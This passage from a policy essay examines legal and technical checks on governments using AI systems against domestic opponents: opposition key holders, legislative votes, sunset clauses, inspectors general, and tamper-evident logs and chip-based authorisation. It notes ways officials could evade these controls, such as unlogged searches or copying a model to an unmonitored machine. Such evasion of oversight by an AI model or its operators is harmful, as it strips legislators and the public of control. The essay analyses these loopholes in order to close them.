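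The Air Force rule is a useful model here. It allows people to depart from the two-person requirement when an emergency immediately threatens someone's safety or a weapon's security, and it excludes war plan exercises. A definition based on immediate physical danger is harder to stretch than one based on "national security".

The way the opposition's key holder is chosen can also defeat the purpose of the rule. If the whole legislature elects the holder, the governing majority can pick someone who won't resist it. Letting only opposition members vote would be better, but an incumbent with a comfortable majority could have some of his supporters form a nominally separate party and vote as opponents. To prevent this, the law could give the key to the largest party outside the government at the last election, and exclude any party that had joined the government's electoral alliance or has held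 ministries since.

Even that rule depends on who controls the party. In 2020 Venezuela's Supreme Court, which was loyal to President Nicolás Maduro, replaced the leaders of three major opposition parties with rivals. The parties kept their names and were still officially the opposition. A law could let a party's elected legislators choose its key holder, so that a new party chairman could not hand over the key. This would help only while the legislators were free to vote, and an incumbent who controls the courts can prosecute them.

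An incumbent could also quietly block the opposition's choice for the post by denying that person a security clearance. Executive agencies usually decide who may see secret material, so the incumbent could reject nominees until the opposition offered someone acceptable. The post should therefore carry the right to see requests without a separate clearance. The holder could still be punished for leaks, as other officials are.

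The American constitution makes a key held by the opposition especially difficult. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that commissioners chosen by congressional leaders could not enforce federal election law, because enforcement is an executive function. The same objection might apply to a key that controls what an intelligence agency does. Congress could require the president to appoint a keyholder from the other party, but the president could pick its most compliant member. A court would be a safer place for the second key, since judges already approve surveillance and the president cannot dismiss them. A vote of Congress would also involve the opposition, but it would decide whether the government has the power at all rather than approve each use.

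An opposition key also gives little protection to people whom both major parties dislike. COINTELPRO continued under presidents of both parties, and many of its targets had little support in either. A government and its main rival might agree to search the records of a new party that threatened them both. Judges would protect these targets better than politicians would, provided that neither party alone had chosen the judges. If the opposition holds a key, a judge should therefore hold one too, and the system should open domestic data only when both agree.

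## Consent of the legislature and sunset clauses

A key holder rules on one request at a time, while a legislature can decide whether the government may use an exempt system at all, for which purposes and until what date. Legislative consent requires a vote before the government may use a power. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Elected governments have long experience with both, mostly in war and surveillance, and have found several ways around them.

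### Germany's vote before soldiers leave

In July 1994 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled on whether the government could send soldiers to Somalia and the Adriatic and put German crews in NATO aircraft over Bosnia. The court allowed such missions but held that the government needs the Bundestag's approval for armed deployments, normally in advance.

Under a 2005 German statute, a government request to deploy soldiers must state the task, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, planned duration and cost. The Bundestag can approve or reject the request but cannot amend it, and it can withdraw its approval later. Most mandates last about a year, so in practice Germany combines consent with a sunset.

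The court has enforced the rule. In 2003, around the start of the Iraq war, German crews flew in NATO surveillance planes over Turkey without a vote. In 2008 the court held that the government should have asked for one, because there were concrete reasons to expect that the crews would be drawn into fighting. The court reached this view even though the planes were unarmed and only gathered information. A court could take a similar view of an AI system that selects targets for others to attack.

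As far as the public record shows, the Bundestag has never refused a military deployment. This may be because governments request only what they expect it to approve, or because members defer to the government. In November 2001, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder wanted to offer 3,900 soldiers for the American campaign against terrorism, and some members of his own coalition planned to vote no. He combined the request with a vote of confidence, so they could stop the deployment only by voting against their own government. He won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

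### The War Powers Resolution

The American rule on military force lets the president act before Congress consents. Under the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over Nixon's veto in November 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The president can take another 30 days if the troops need it to leave safely.

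In 1999 President Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, although a resolution supporting the air war failed in the House on a tied vote. In 2011 President Barack Obama's administration kept bombing Libya past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. It argued that the operation no longer amounted to "hostilities", because American forces were not on the ground or exchanging fire and were in little danger. An exempt system that reads tax returns puts no soldiers in danger, so a law triggered by "hostilities" in this sense would not apply to it.

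The War Powers Resolution originally let Congress end a military operation by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court struck down that kind of vote in a case about a different law, *INS v. Chadha* (1983), so Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Trump vetoed the measure, and the Senate's 53–45 vote to override him fell 13 votes short of the required two-thirds.

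Even a legislature's genuine consent can last too long. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and set no end date. Presidents of both parties later relied on that authorisation to fight groups that did not exist in 2001.

The German order, in which the legislature votes first, is much safer for an exempt system. An incumbent could search the opposition's records and use the results within 60 days, and he would still know what he had found even if the legislature later voted against the use.

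### When software counts as deployed

A rule requiring the legislature's consent to deploy AI needs a definition of deployment that does not depend on physical movement. Moving an army takes weeks, and journalists can watch it leave, but an agency can start another copy of a model in minutes, or give a system that already reads foreign messages a new instruction and access to a domestic database.

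The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would require the defence secretary to notify two congressional committees 15 days before the "initial operational deployment" of each category of high-consequence AI. One category is the analysis of people inside the United States. The bill defines operational deployment as using an AI system in a real military mission or activity, other than tests and training in a controlled environment.

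The definition sensibly depends on use rather than location. But the bill requires notice, not consent, and only for the first use in each category. Once the committees had heard about one domestic project, the Pentagon could start another without telling them. An agency might also describe a search of real donors' records as a test.

A stricter law could treat it as a new deployment whenever the government gives a system a new purpose, data source or way to act. The terms of a German mandate can be adapted fairly well to AI systems.

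| A German mandate states | A mandate for an exempt system could state |
|---|---|
| Task | Permitted purposes, with lawful political activity excluded |
| Area | Databases and networks the system may reach |
| Maximum number of soldiers | Maximum number of copies running at once |
| Capabilities | Tools it may use, such as sending messages or filing cases |
| Duration | Date on which the system must stop |

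The limit on copies would matter most for audits and investigations. If a system needs ten minutes to check a file, one copy running day and night can check about 53,000 files a year, so an agency would have to choose its cases. A thousand copies could check about 53 million, enough to examine most of the adults in a medium-sized country.

A very detailed mandate would force the legislature to vote every week, and members would soon stop reading what they approved, but a vague one would repeat the mistake of September 2001. An annual vote on these terms, with smaller changes left to the key holders, seems a reasonable compromise.

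### How a sunset clause moves the burden

Opponents of a permanent power have to pass a law to end it, which the president can veto, whereas a power with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters pass a law to keep it. The table shows the case where every member of Congress votes and the president wants the power.

| | Permanent power | Power with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to end it | 67 senators and 290 representatives | 51 senators or 218 representatives |
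| Votes needed to keep it | 34 senators or 146 representatives | A majority in both chambers |

In the Senate, a minority of 41 senators can usually end a power that has a sunset clause by blocking its renewal, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic.

Congress should make any ban on using AI against lawful opponents permanent, for the same reason that permissions should expire. An incumbent would need both chambers to repeal a permanent ban, but he could simply wait for a temporary one to lapse.

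The American constitution places a similar limit on the army, which Congress may not fund for more than two years at a time. A trained AI model costs far less to keep running than an army, so control of the budget would restrain it less.

### The Sedition Act of 1798

A sunset clause can also serve the incumbent who writes it. In July 1798, with war against France looming, the Federalist majority in Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous and malicious" writing against the government, either house of Congress or the president. The act protected President John Adams, a Federalist, but not Vice President Thomas Jefferson, who led the opposition.

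Federal prosecutors used the Sedition Act of 1798 mainly against newspaper editors and politicians who supported Jefferson. Matthew Lyon, a congressman from Vermont, went to prison for four months for criticising President Adams, and his voters re-elected him while he was there. The editor Thomas Cooper was sentenced to six months in 1800, an election year.

The Sedition Act of 1798 expired on 3 March 1801, the day before the next presidential term began. The Federalists could use it throughout the campaign of 1800, but Jefferson could not use it against them if he won. He did win. The House narrowly rejected an attempt to extend the law, and Jefferson pardoned the people convicted under it.

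The sunset clause ended the power, but only after the election in which the Federalists had most use for it. A legislature that authorised an exempt system would need to avoid the same timing. It could let the authority expire a few months into each new legislature, so that newly elected members decided on renewal. Because the expiry date alone would not protect candidates, the legislature could also forbid any domestic use during a campaign.

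### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September attacks. Section 215 let the FBI ask the secret surveillance court for an order to obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, such as business records. The section was due to expire at the end of 2005.

Congress renewed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in 2006, after two short extensions, and kept renewing it until 2011, when lawmakers extended it to June 2015. Also in 2006, the surveillance court secretly accepted that Section 215 allowed the NSA to collect the records of nearly all American telephone calls. The public learned this in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

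The 2015 deadline gave critics leverage, because supporters of the programme would lose Section 215 altogether if they blocked a new law. The section lapsed for about a day and a half before Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records.

Section 215 expired for good in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal that Trump would sign. The FBI kept the narrower power over business records that it had held before 2001. It could also continue to use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the deadline.

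The sunset therefore probably did more than a permanent law would have. But the bulk collection ran under it for nine years, and the deadline had an effect only after a leak.

### Section 702 and the lapse of 2026

Section 702, the power to collect foreigners' messages that FBI staff misused to search for Americans, has had an end date since 2008.

| Year | What Congress did | Next end date |
|---|---|---|
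| 2008 | Created the power | December 2012 |
| 2012 | Renewed it unchanged | December 2017 |
| 2018 | Renewed it after a short extension, with a narrow court-order rule for some criminal cases | December 2023 |
| 2023 | Extended it in the annual defence bill | April 2024 |
| 2024 | Renewed it with tighter rules on searches | April 2026 |
| 2026 | Passed short extensions, then let it lapse | None |

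In 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

In April 2026 House Republicans tried and failed to renew Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for five years, and Congress then extended the deadline by ten days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026). On 29 April the House voted 235–191 to renew the law until 2029, attaching the renewal to an unrelated bill and adding a ban on a Federal Reserve digital currency. On 5 June the Senate refused, by 52 votes to 47, to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

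By then another extension had moved the deadline to 12 June, and Trump had announced that Bill Pulte, the housing regulator who had accused several of Trump's opponents of mortgage fraud, would become acting director of national intelligence. Democrats feared that Pulte would use Section 702 data for political purposes, according to Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination*. Trump nominated someone else for the permanent post, but Democrats wanted a guarantee that Pulte would not fill it in the meantime. On 11 June a three-week extension needed two-thirds of the House and lost by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*.

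Congress's refusal to renew Section 702 is unusually good evidence for sunset clauses. Legislators feared that an incumbent would use this surveillance power against his opponents, and they refused to renew it while his party controlled both chambers. If Section 702 had been permanent, there would have been no renewal vote after Pulte's appointment.

Yet the government kept collecting messages after the lapse. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the surveillance court approves the programme for a year at a time, and that by law each approval stays valid for its full term even if Congress has not renewed the underlying power. The court had last approved the programme in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the lapse. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the lapse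 had not substantially reduced collection, though he feared that internet companies might stop cooperating.

Members who voted no knew that nothing would shut down the next day. The delay made a no vote easier to cast but less effective against the danger they feared. A director who wanted to look up a political opponent still had nine months, an entire campaign season, to do it.

### Renewals inside larger bills

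Supporters of Section 702 have tried to avoid another separate vote. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said in November that renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. The obvious candidate was the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. Jim Himes, who is due to become chair of the House Intelligence Committee in January, told Politico that he would prefer to renew the law before the new Democratic majority arrives. He expects that majority to pass "a very different 702", according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?*

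More than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of any must-pass bill. They argue that AI makes it cheaper than ever to analyse Americans' data and reveal their associations and beliefs, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. On 18 November it was still unclear whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

Bundling a renewal with other legislation undoes much of what a sunset clause achieves. A member who would vote against a surveillance power by itself may be unwilling to vote against a bill that also funds soldiers' pay. A law creating an exempt system could require a separate vote on each renewal. A later Congress could override that requirement in the same bill that renewed the power, but the requirement would at least make the manoeuvre visible.

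### How often sunset clauses end a power

No systematic study seems to have counted how often sunset clauses end security powers. Including short extensions, Congress faced at least 18 deadlines for Section 215 and Section 702 and missed three by a day or more. One lapse lasted less than two days, one ended the power and one is still unresolved. Two famous cases cannot give a general rate, but they suggest that renewal is the normal outcome.

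Temporary powers in other democracies have also tended to last. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within weeks, police used it to put at least 24 climate activists under house arrest during an international summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times, then put several of its powers into ordinary law in 2017.

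Members of parliament have a reason to renew expiring powers. Voters may blame them if they end a power and an attack follows, but few voters will learn that a renewed power was unnecessary. Fear of blame would probably also lead members to renew the authorization for an exempt AI system, particularly if a foreign rival had one too.

### The AI Guardrails Act and the defence bill

In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the bill that comes closest to banning the use of military AI against domestic opponents. It would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, conduct domestic mass surveillance, or kill without human involvement, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act*. BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that Slotkin has argued the dispute between Anthropic and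 the Pentagon might not have happened if such limits had already been law.

Slotkin intended her bill to influence the defence bill for fiscal 2027, and it seems to have done so. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Senate's version prohibits the same three uses as her bill, including certain kinds of domestic surveillance. It also drops a waiver that she had allowed for autonomous weapons. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, found the committee's text less specific on domestic surveillance than the bills of other Democratic senators. The House version mainly directs the Pentagon to update its own policy.

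Neither proposal had become law by the start of December 2026. The Senate failed to open debate on its defence bill in July, when a motion that needed 60 votes got 50, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version but only a committee had approved the Senate's, as Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final text in late November. The same law could therefore both restrict the Pentagon's AI surveillance and restore Section 702.

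Slotkin's ban would cover the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which belong to the Pentagon, and would have applied to the NSA's watch lists and the Army's files on civilians. It would not cover the FBI, the tax agency or the Department of Homeland Security, which are better placed to harm an opponent. Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill goes further in one respect, by also applying its limits when the Pentagon supports another federal agency, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. That would make it harder for the police to borrow a military system.

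Officials could also exploit the wording of a ban. They could argue that a few dozen investigations of prominent donors are not "mass" surveillance. Schiff's bill forbids profiling people based "solely" on constitutionally protected activities, so an incumbent who found a real mistake in a donor's tax return could say that politics was not his only reason. A ban would be harder to avoid if it covered any use of AI against people because of their lawful political activity, even when officials also had another reason.

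### When the incumbent's party controls the legislature

Consent requirements and sunset clauses leave the decision to legislators, so these safeguards are weakest when the incumbent's own party holds the majority. Such majorities are common. Between January 2003 and January 2027, one party held the US presidency and both chambers of Congress for 12 of the 24 years. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, a government normally needs a majority in the lower house to hold office.

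The lapse of Section 702 shows that a governing party does not always vote as a bloc. Seven Republican senators opposed the renewal on 5 June, and the bill would have failed that day even under simple majority rule. But several Republican critics had distrusted surveillance for years. A new system that a popular president presented as vital against China might not divide his party in the same way.

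A supermajority requirement would force the incumbent to win over some opponents. Germany's coalition won 328 of the Bundestag's 630 seats in 2025, 12 more than it needed for a majority. If using an exempt system on domestic data required two-thirds, or 420 votes, the government would need 92 votes from other parties. The legislature could still authorise the system's use against foreign threats by simple majority, so the opposition could not leave the country unprotected by withholding its votes.

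Under South Africa's constitution, parliament can extend a state of emergency once by a simple majority, but every later extension needs 60% of the members. This rising threshold is a good model for renewals, since the case for an emergency power usually weakens as the emergency recedes. Bruce Ackerman, an American legal scholar, proposed in 2004 that the threshold for emergency powers keep rising until it reached 80%.

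A fixed threshold for legislative consent does not constrain a party with enough seats to meet it alone. The African National Congress held more than 60% of the seats in South Africa's National Assembly from 1994 to 2019. In Hungary, Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats in March 2020, when Prime Minister Viktor Orbán asked for the power to rule by decree during the pandemic. Opposition parties offered to support him if the law expired after 90 days. Fidesz refused and passed the law without an end date.

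The law could instead require approval from a set share of the members outside the governing parties. This would work regardless of the size of the governing majority, but it would have the same problems as an opposition key, including sham opposition parties and bargaining over unrelated matters.

In all of these versions, an incumbent with a large enough majority could change the rule unless the constitution protects it. A vote still has some value because members have to support the power in public, and some may later lose their seats because of it. The Federalists never won the presidency or either chamber of Congress again after 1800, although the Sedition Act was only one of their problems.

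### Votes on secret programmes

Legislators cannot give meaningful consent to something that nobody has explained to them. In July 2003 the White House briefed a few congressional leaders on Bush's secret surveillance programme, so the administration could say that it had informed Congress. Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of those briefed, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate the programme because he was neither a lawyer nor a technician and could not consult his staff. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope.

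Before Congress voted to renew Section 215 in 2011, the Justice Department sent it a classified paper on the bulk collection of phone records. The House Intelligence Committee did not share the paper with the rest of the House, and many members therefore renewed the power without knowing its main use.

A similar dispute arose in 2026 over the agencies' unlogged filter searches of Section 702 data. An opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, complains that the administration has kept secret a court ruling that criticized the searches, while telling Congress that the FBI follows the rules more than 99% of the time. Members who have not seen the ruling have little basis for judging that figure.

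Trump has also told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to coordinate their answers with the White House, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. This can have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting classified material, but a contractor's engineers might be the only people outside the executive branch who could tell Congress what an exempt system does.

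Foreign targets and technical weaknesses should stay classified, but a foreign enemy would learn very little from knowing the types of domestic data the system may read, the number of residents affected or the legal interpretation behind its use. If the government refuses to publish this information before the legislature votes, the authority should lapse.

### Emergency exceptions

The German government may deploy soldiers before the Bundestag votes if there is imminent danger, but it must then ask for approval at once and withdraw them if the Bundestag refuses. In February 2011, German military aircraft evacuated 132 people from the Libyan desert without a Bundestag vote. The Constitutional Court held in 2015 that a mission that has already ended does not need approval, although the government must promptly inform the Bundestag about it.

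This is sensible for an evacuation, because a vote could not undo it. The same rule for general AI would exempt many of the worst abuses, because a search of every opposition member's tax records could be over before the legislature met. Gillibrand's bill has a similar weakness, since it would let the Pentagon notify Congress up to 48 hours after a deployment in "extraordinary circumstances".

The legislature should therefore vote even if the emergency use has already ended. If it refused approval, officials would have to destroy the results, and prosecutors could not use them in court. The exception also has to be narrow, as with emergency approvals by key holders. It could cover attacks in progress and exclude any search that selects people by their politics.

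### What happens to the system when the authority lapses

When a law authorising a model expires, the model's weights, the data it has read and the lists it has compiled stay on the computers, and several agencies may hold copies. Tasks that officials started before the deadline could run for weeks afterwards. The nine extra months of Section 702 show how much these details matter.

Deleting the weights would be the most reliable solution if inspectors could find every copy. But training a replacement might take months and cost a great deal, so legislators worried about foreign attacks would hesitate to allow the deletion. If refusing renewal destroyed the country's best defence system, almost no legislator would refuse, and the sunset would never take effect.

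It would be better to let domestic authority expire separately. The agency would lose access to residents' data and have to stop every task that used it, but could keep working on foreign targets. If the whole authority lapsed, the government could keep the model's weights encrypted, with the keys divided among independent holders, until the legislature voted again.

Chips could also enforce the default by requiring a new digital authorisation every few months, which an officer of the legislature would issue only after a vote. Without it, the system would stop. An incumbent could not keep it running merely by delaying the order to switch it off, and would have to tamper with the chips.

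The law should also treat any lists and models produced with the system as part of it, and require officials to delete the domestic ones by a fixed date. A list of 4,000 suspected organisers is just as useful to the police after the model that compiled it is shut down. Engineers can also train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one and keep much of its skill at a particular task. Agencies can delete data on a large scale. In 2018 the NSA began deleting all the call records it had obtained since 2015 under the Freedom Act's replacement for bulk collection, because phone companies had sent it data it had no right to receive.

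## Who can find out whether the safeguards are kept

Two-person rules, votes and expiry dates restrain an incumbent only if somebody would notice him breaking them. Prosecutors cannot charge an official over a search they have never heard of, and a legislature will not end a power because of abuses nobody has reported to it.

A secret search of phone records leaves no trace that the target can see. A donor who gets an audit letter knows about the audit, but not whether a computer chose her return at random or because of her politics. That information is in government records, which are usually controlled by the people it would embarrass. It may also come out too late. Even the recent cases of secret surveillance took between one and five years to become public, and an incumbent may need secrecy only for the months before an election.

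The table lists the main ways an abuse can come to light in the United States.

| Channel | Information available | Who can remove or starve it | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Recorded instructions and searches | Whoever runs the computers, unless outsiders hold proof of the contents | Nothing |
| Inspectors general | One agency's files and staff | The president, by dismissal; Congress and the White House, through money | Documents from outside the government, but no change in policy |
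| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes, including secret files | The president, by dismissing members or leaving seats empty | Nothing without the attorney general |
| Eight congressional leaders | What officials tell them | The White House, by not briefing them | Nothing on their own |
| Courts | What the two sides submit | Congress, by limiting what courts may hear; the executive, by claiming secrecy | Documents, testimony, an end to the programme |
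| Whistleblowers | Their own work | Employers, by dismissal or loss of clearance | Nothing |
| The press | Sources and public records | Investigators, by pursuing sources | Some records, under freedom of information law |

### Logs that the operator cannot alter

An ordinary log is a file, and an administrator can delete lines from it. Engineers can make deletions visible with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text and that changes completely if one letter changes. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

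*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*)

Here *H* is the program and *hₙ* is the fingerprint of entry *n*. If an official deletes entry 500, every later fingerprint changes. He could recompute the chain, but the result would not match a fingerprint that someone outside the agency already held. An agency could therefore send its latest fingerprint to a court and to the opposition every hour without revealing the secret entries. The company Surety began printing such fingerprints in the New York Times in 1995 so that its customers could prove how old their documents were.

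A hash chain proves that nobody has changed the log, but not that the log is complete. The FBI's unlogged filter searches would have left the chain intact. Staff could also copy a model to a machine that keeps no log. The chips should therefore write the log, and inspectors should count the machines.

Somebody also has to read the log and act on it. Sania and colleagues use the term "symbolic safeguards" for accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces. They found that centralised systems under executive control often fall outside formal oversight, particularly in security and military institutions. An exempt system would probably belong to one of these institutions.

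A complete log can also endanger the people who report abuse, because it records which analyst opened the incriminating file. If managers can search it freely, they can identify the whistleblower. Only an outside inspector should have the right to search the whole log.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste and wrongdoing from inside a US agency. Inspectors can read the agency's files and report to Congress, but they cannot order the agency to stop anything. At the Pentagon, the defence secretary can halt an investigation to protect intelligence or operational plans, but must then tell Congress. A secretary could use that power to shield an exempt system from investigation.

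In 2019 Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, helped expose President Trump's request that Ukraine's president investigate Joe Biden, then a leading candidate to run against Trump. An intelligence officer had complained about the phone call in which Trump made the request, and Atkinson found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress, but Atkinson told the intelligence committees that it existed. The House impeached Trump, who said the call was perfect, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump dismissed Atkinson, saying he had lost confidence in him.

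In 2022, Congress responded to that and other dismissals. Law & Crime reports that a president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" before removing an inspector general.

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities", and gave Congress no notice. They included the inspectors general of all but two cabinet departments, according to The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025). Eight of the 17 sued, including Robert Storch of the Department of Defense.

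Government lawyers argued that the law lets a president remove inspectors "at any time and with no preconditions". They said the notice requirement is in a separate sentence, grammatically unconnected to that power, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. ABC News' *Trump probably 'violated the law' when he fired independent watchdogs, judge says* reports that one of the lawyers conceded at a hearing in March that Trump had not complied with the notice requirement.

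Judge Ana Reyes rejected the grammatical argument in September 2025. "President Trump violated the IGA [Inspector General Act]. That much is obvious," she wrote, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. But she refused to reinstate the eight fired inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and remove them again 30 days later. The case continues, and in July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for a ruling without a trial, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

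Reyes's reasoning makes the notice rule almost useless as a safeguard. The 30 days' notice would give Congress a chance to ask what an inspector was investigating, but a president who skips it risks, at most, an order to give the inspector back pay. A better law would keep the inspector in the post, with full access, until the notice period ended.

A president can also weaken inspectors general without dismissing them. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports them, and several of their websites went offline. But Trump had kept the Justice Department's inspector general in January 2025, and that office still published its review of FBI searches later that year.

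### The privacy board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004 to examine counterterrorism programmes. The board was at first part of the White House, which made more than 200 changes to its first report, and one member, Lanny Davis, resigned over them. In 2007 Congress moved the board out of the White House, gave its five members six-year terms, and allowed no more than three members from the same party. Judge Reggie Walton recounts this history in an opinion attached to a filing in the D.C. Circuit's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

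The board may read classified files, but Congress twice declined to give it subpoena power. A majority of its members can ask the attorney general to subpoena someone outside the government, but the attorney general may refuse if he explains why in writing. The board's remit is also limited to terrorism, so it would not cover selective tax audits.

In January 2025 the White House dismissed all three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board without giving a reason. With one seat already vacant, this left one Republican on a board that needs three members for much of its work. Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. They said the board was very unlikely to finish its report on Section 702 before Congress had to vote on renewal.

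The board's staff published its own report in April 2026, shortly before that deadline. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA from the Privacy* (2026), a blog post that welcomed the report, the staff put the FBI's compliance with the search rules at 98.5% and worried that agents might now be avoiding proper searches. The staff also found that the FBI now records use of its filter tool. The weakened board could therefore still inform Congress. But the law requires the board's own reports to include minority views, and the members most likely to write them had gone.

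### The president's power to dismiss

In the privacy board case, the administration argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must be able to remove the officials who exercise it. It also pointed out that the board's statute does not limit the removal of members. Its lawyers said that if courts inferred a limit anyway, a president could not dismiss a member even for serious misconduct.

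Walton ruled in May 2025 that Congress had implied a limit on removing board members when it made the board independent. He wrote that members would otherwise be "beholden to the very authority" they oversee, according to The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. On 1 July, three D.C. Circuit judges suspended his ruling in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They said that Congress must limit removal in very clear language, and that courts infer a limit only for officials who decide cases as judges do. The board's loss of its quorum did not change their decision, because the Supreme Court had let dismissals at other agencies stand for the time being despite a similar argument.

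Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that the appeal then waited for a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. On 29 June 2026 the Court held, six to three, that Congress may not protect the commissioners from dismissal. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority overruled a 1935 precedent. The dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies date back to 1887. The same day, the Court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors, citing the bank's distinct history.

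The majority's democratic argument is that officials answer to the president and the president answers to voters. This is a serious argument about an agency that writes rules and sues companies, but it is much weaker for an inspector who only reads files and reports findings, because voters cannot judge a president on abuses they never learn about. The Court described executive power as carrying out a law "against private parties", which the privacy board does not do. The board's case remains open. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* that in November a lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten told the appeals court that Congress had shown its intent in 2007 by deleting a crucial clause from the board's statute.

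An inspector who works for Congress would be safer from dismissal by the president. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the majority in *Slaughter*, which accepted that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Congress already has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. But the office may not sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. A law on exempt systems would have to remove that exception.

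The Congressional Research Service also suggests quorum rules that Congress could use to restrain agencies that have lost their independence. A quorum rule would weaken a body of inspectors, however, because a president could break the quorum by dismissing members. Any one remaining inspector should be able to open an inquiry and publish the result.

### Briefings for eight members of Congress

Since 1980, American law has let the president tell only eight members of Congress about the most sensitive covert operations. They are the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on both intelligence committees. Four of them always come from the party opposing the president, so he has to tell some of his main rivals. The law concerns operations abroad, but George W. Bush's White House briefed the leaders in much the same way about his surveillance programme.

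The eight members of Congress who are briefed hear only what officials choose to tell them, and they generally cannot bring staff. None can issue a subpoena alone; a committee can, but its majority usually decides whether to. An opposition leader who learned of an abuse could reveal it in Congress, where the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say. Senator Mike Gravel did this in 1971, when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. But few leaders would risk this based on a briefing they could not check, and officials are unlikely to brief opposition leaders about a search of the leaders' own records.

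### People who cannot prove they were watched

Courts can compel more disclosure than anyone else, but someone has to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They believed the government was intercepting their calls with foreign clients and sources, and some had flown abroad to talk in person.

The Supreme Court dismissed the plaintiffs' case by five votes to four because they lacked standing, the concrete injury needed to sue in federal court. A threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", and the majority thought theirs depended on several guesses. The government would have to target their contacts, choose Section 702 to do it, get the secret court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up the plaintiffs' own words among them. The cost of the flights did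 not count as an injury because the plaintiffs had chosen to spend the money out of fear of surveillance. The dissenters thought interception was about as likely as most things that common sense predicts.

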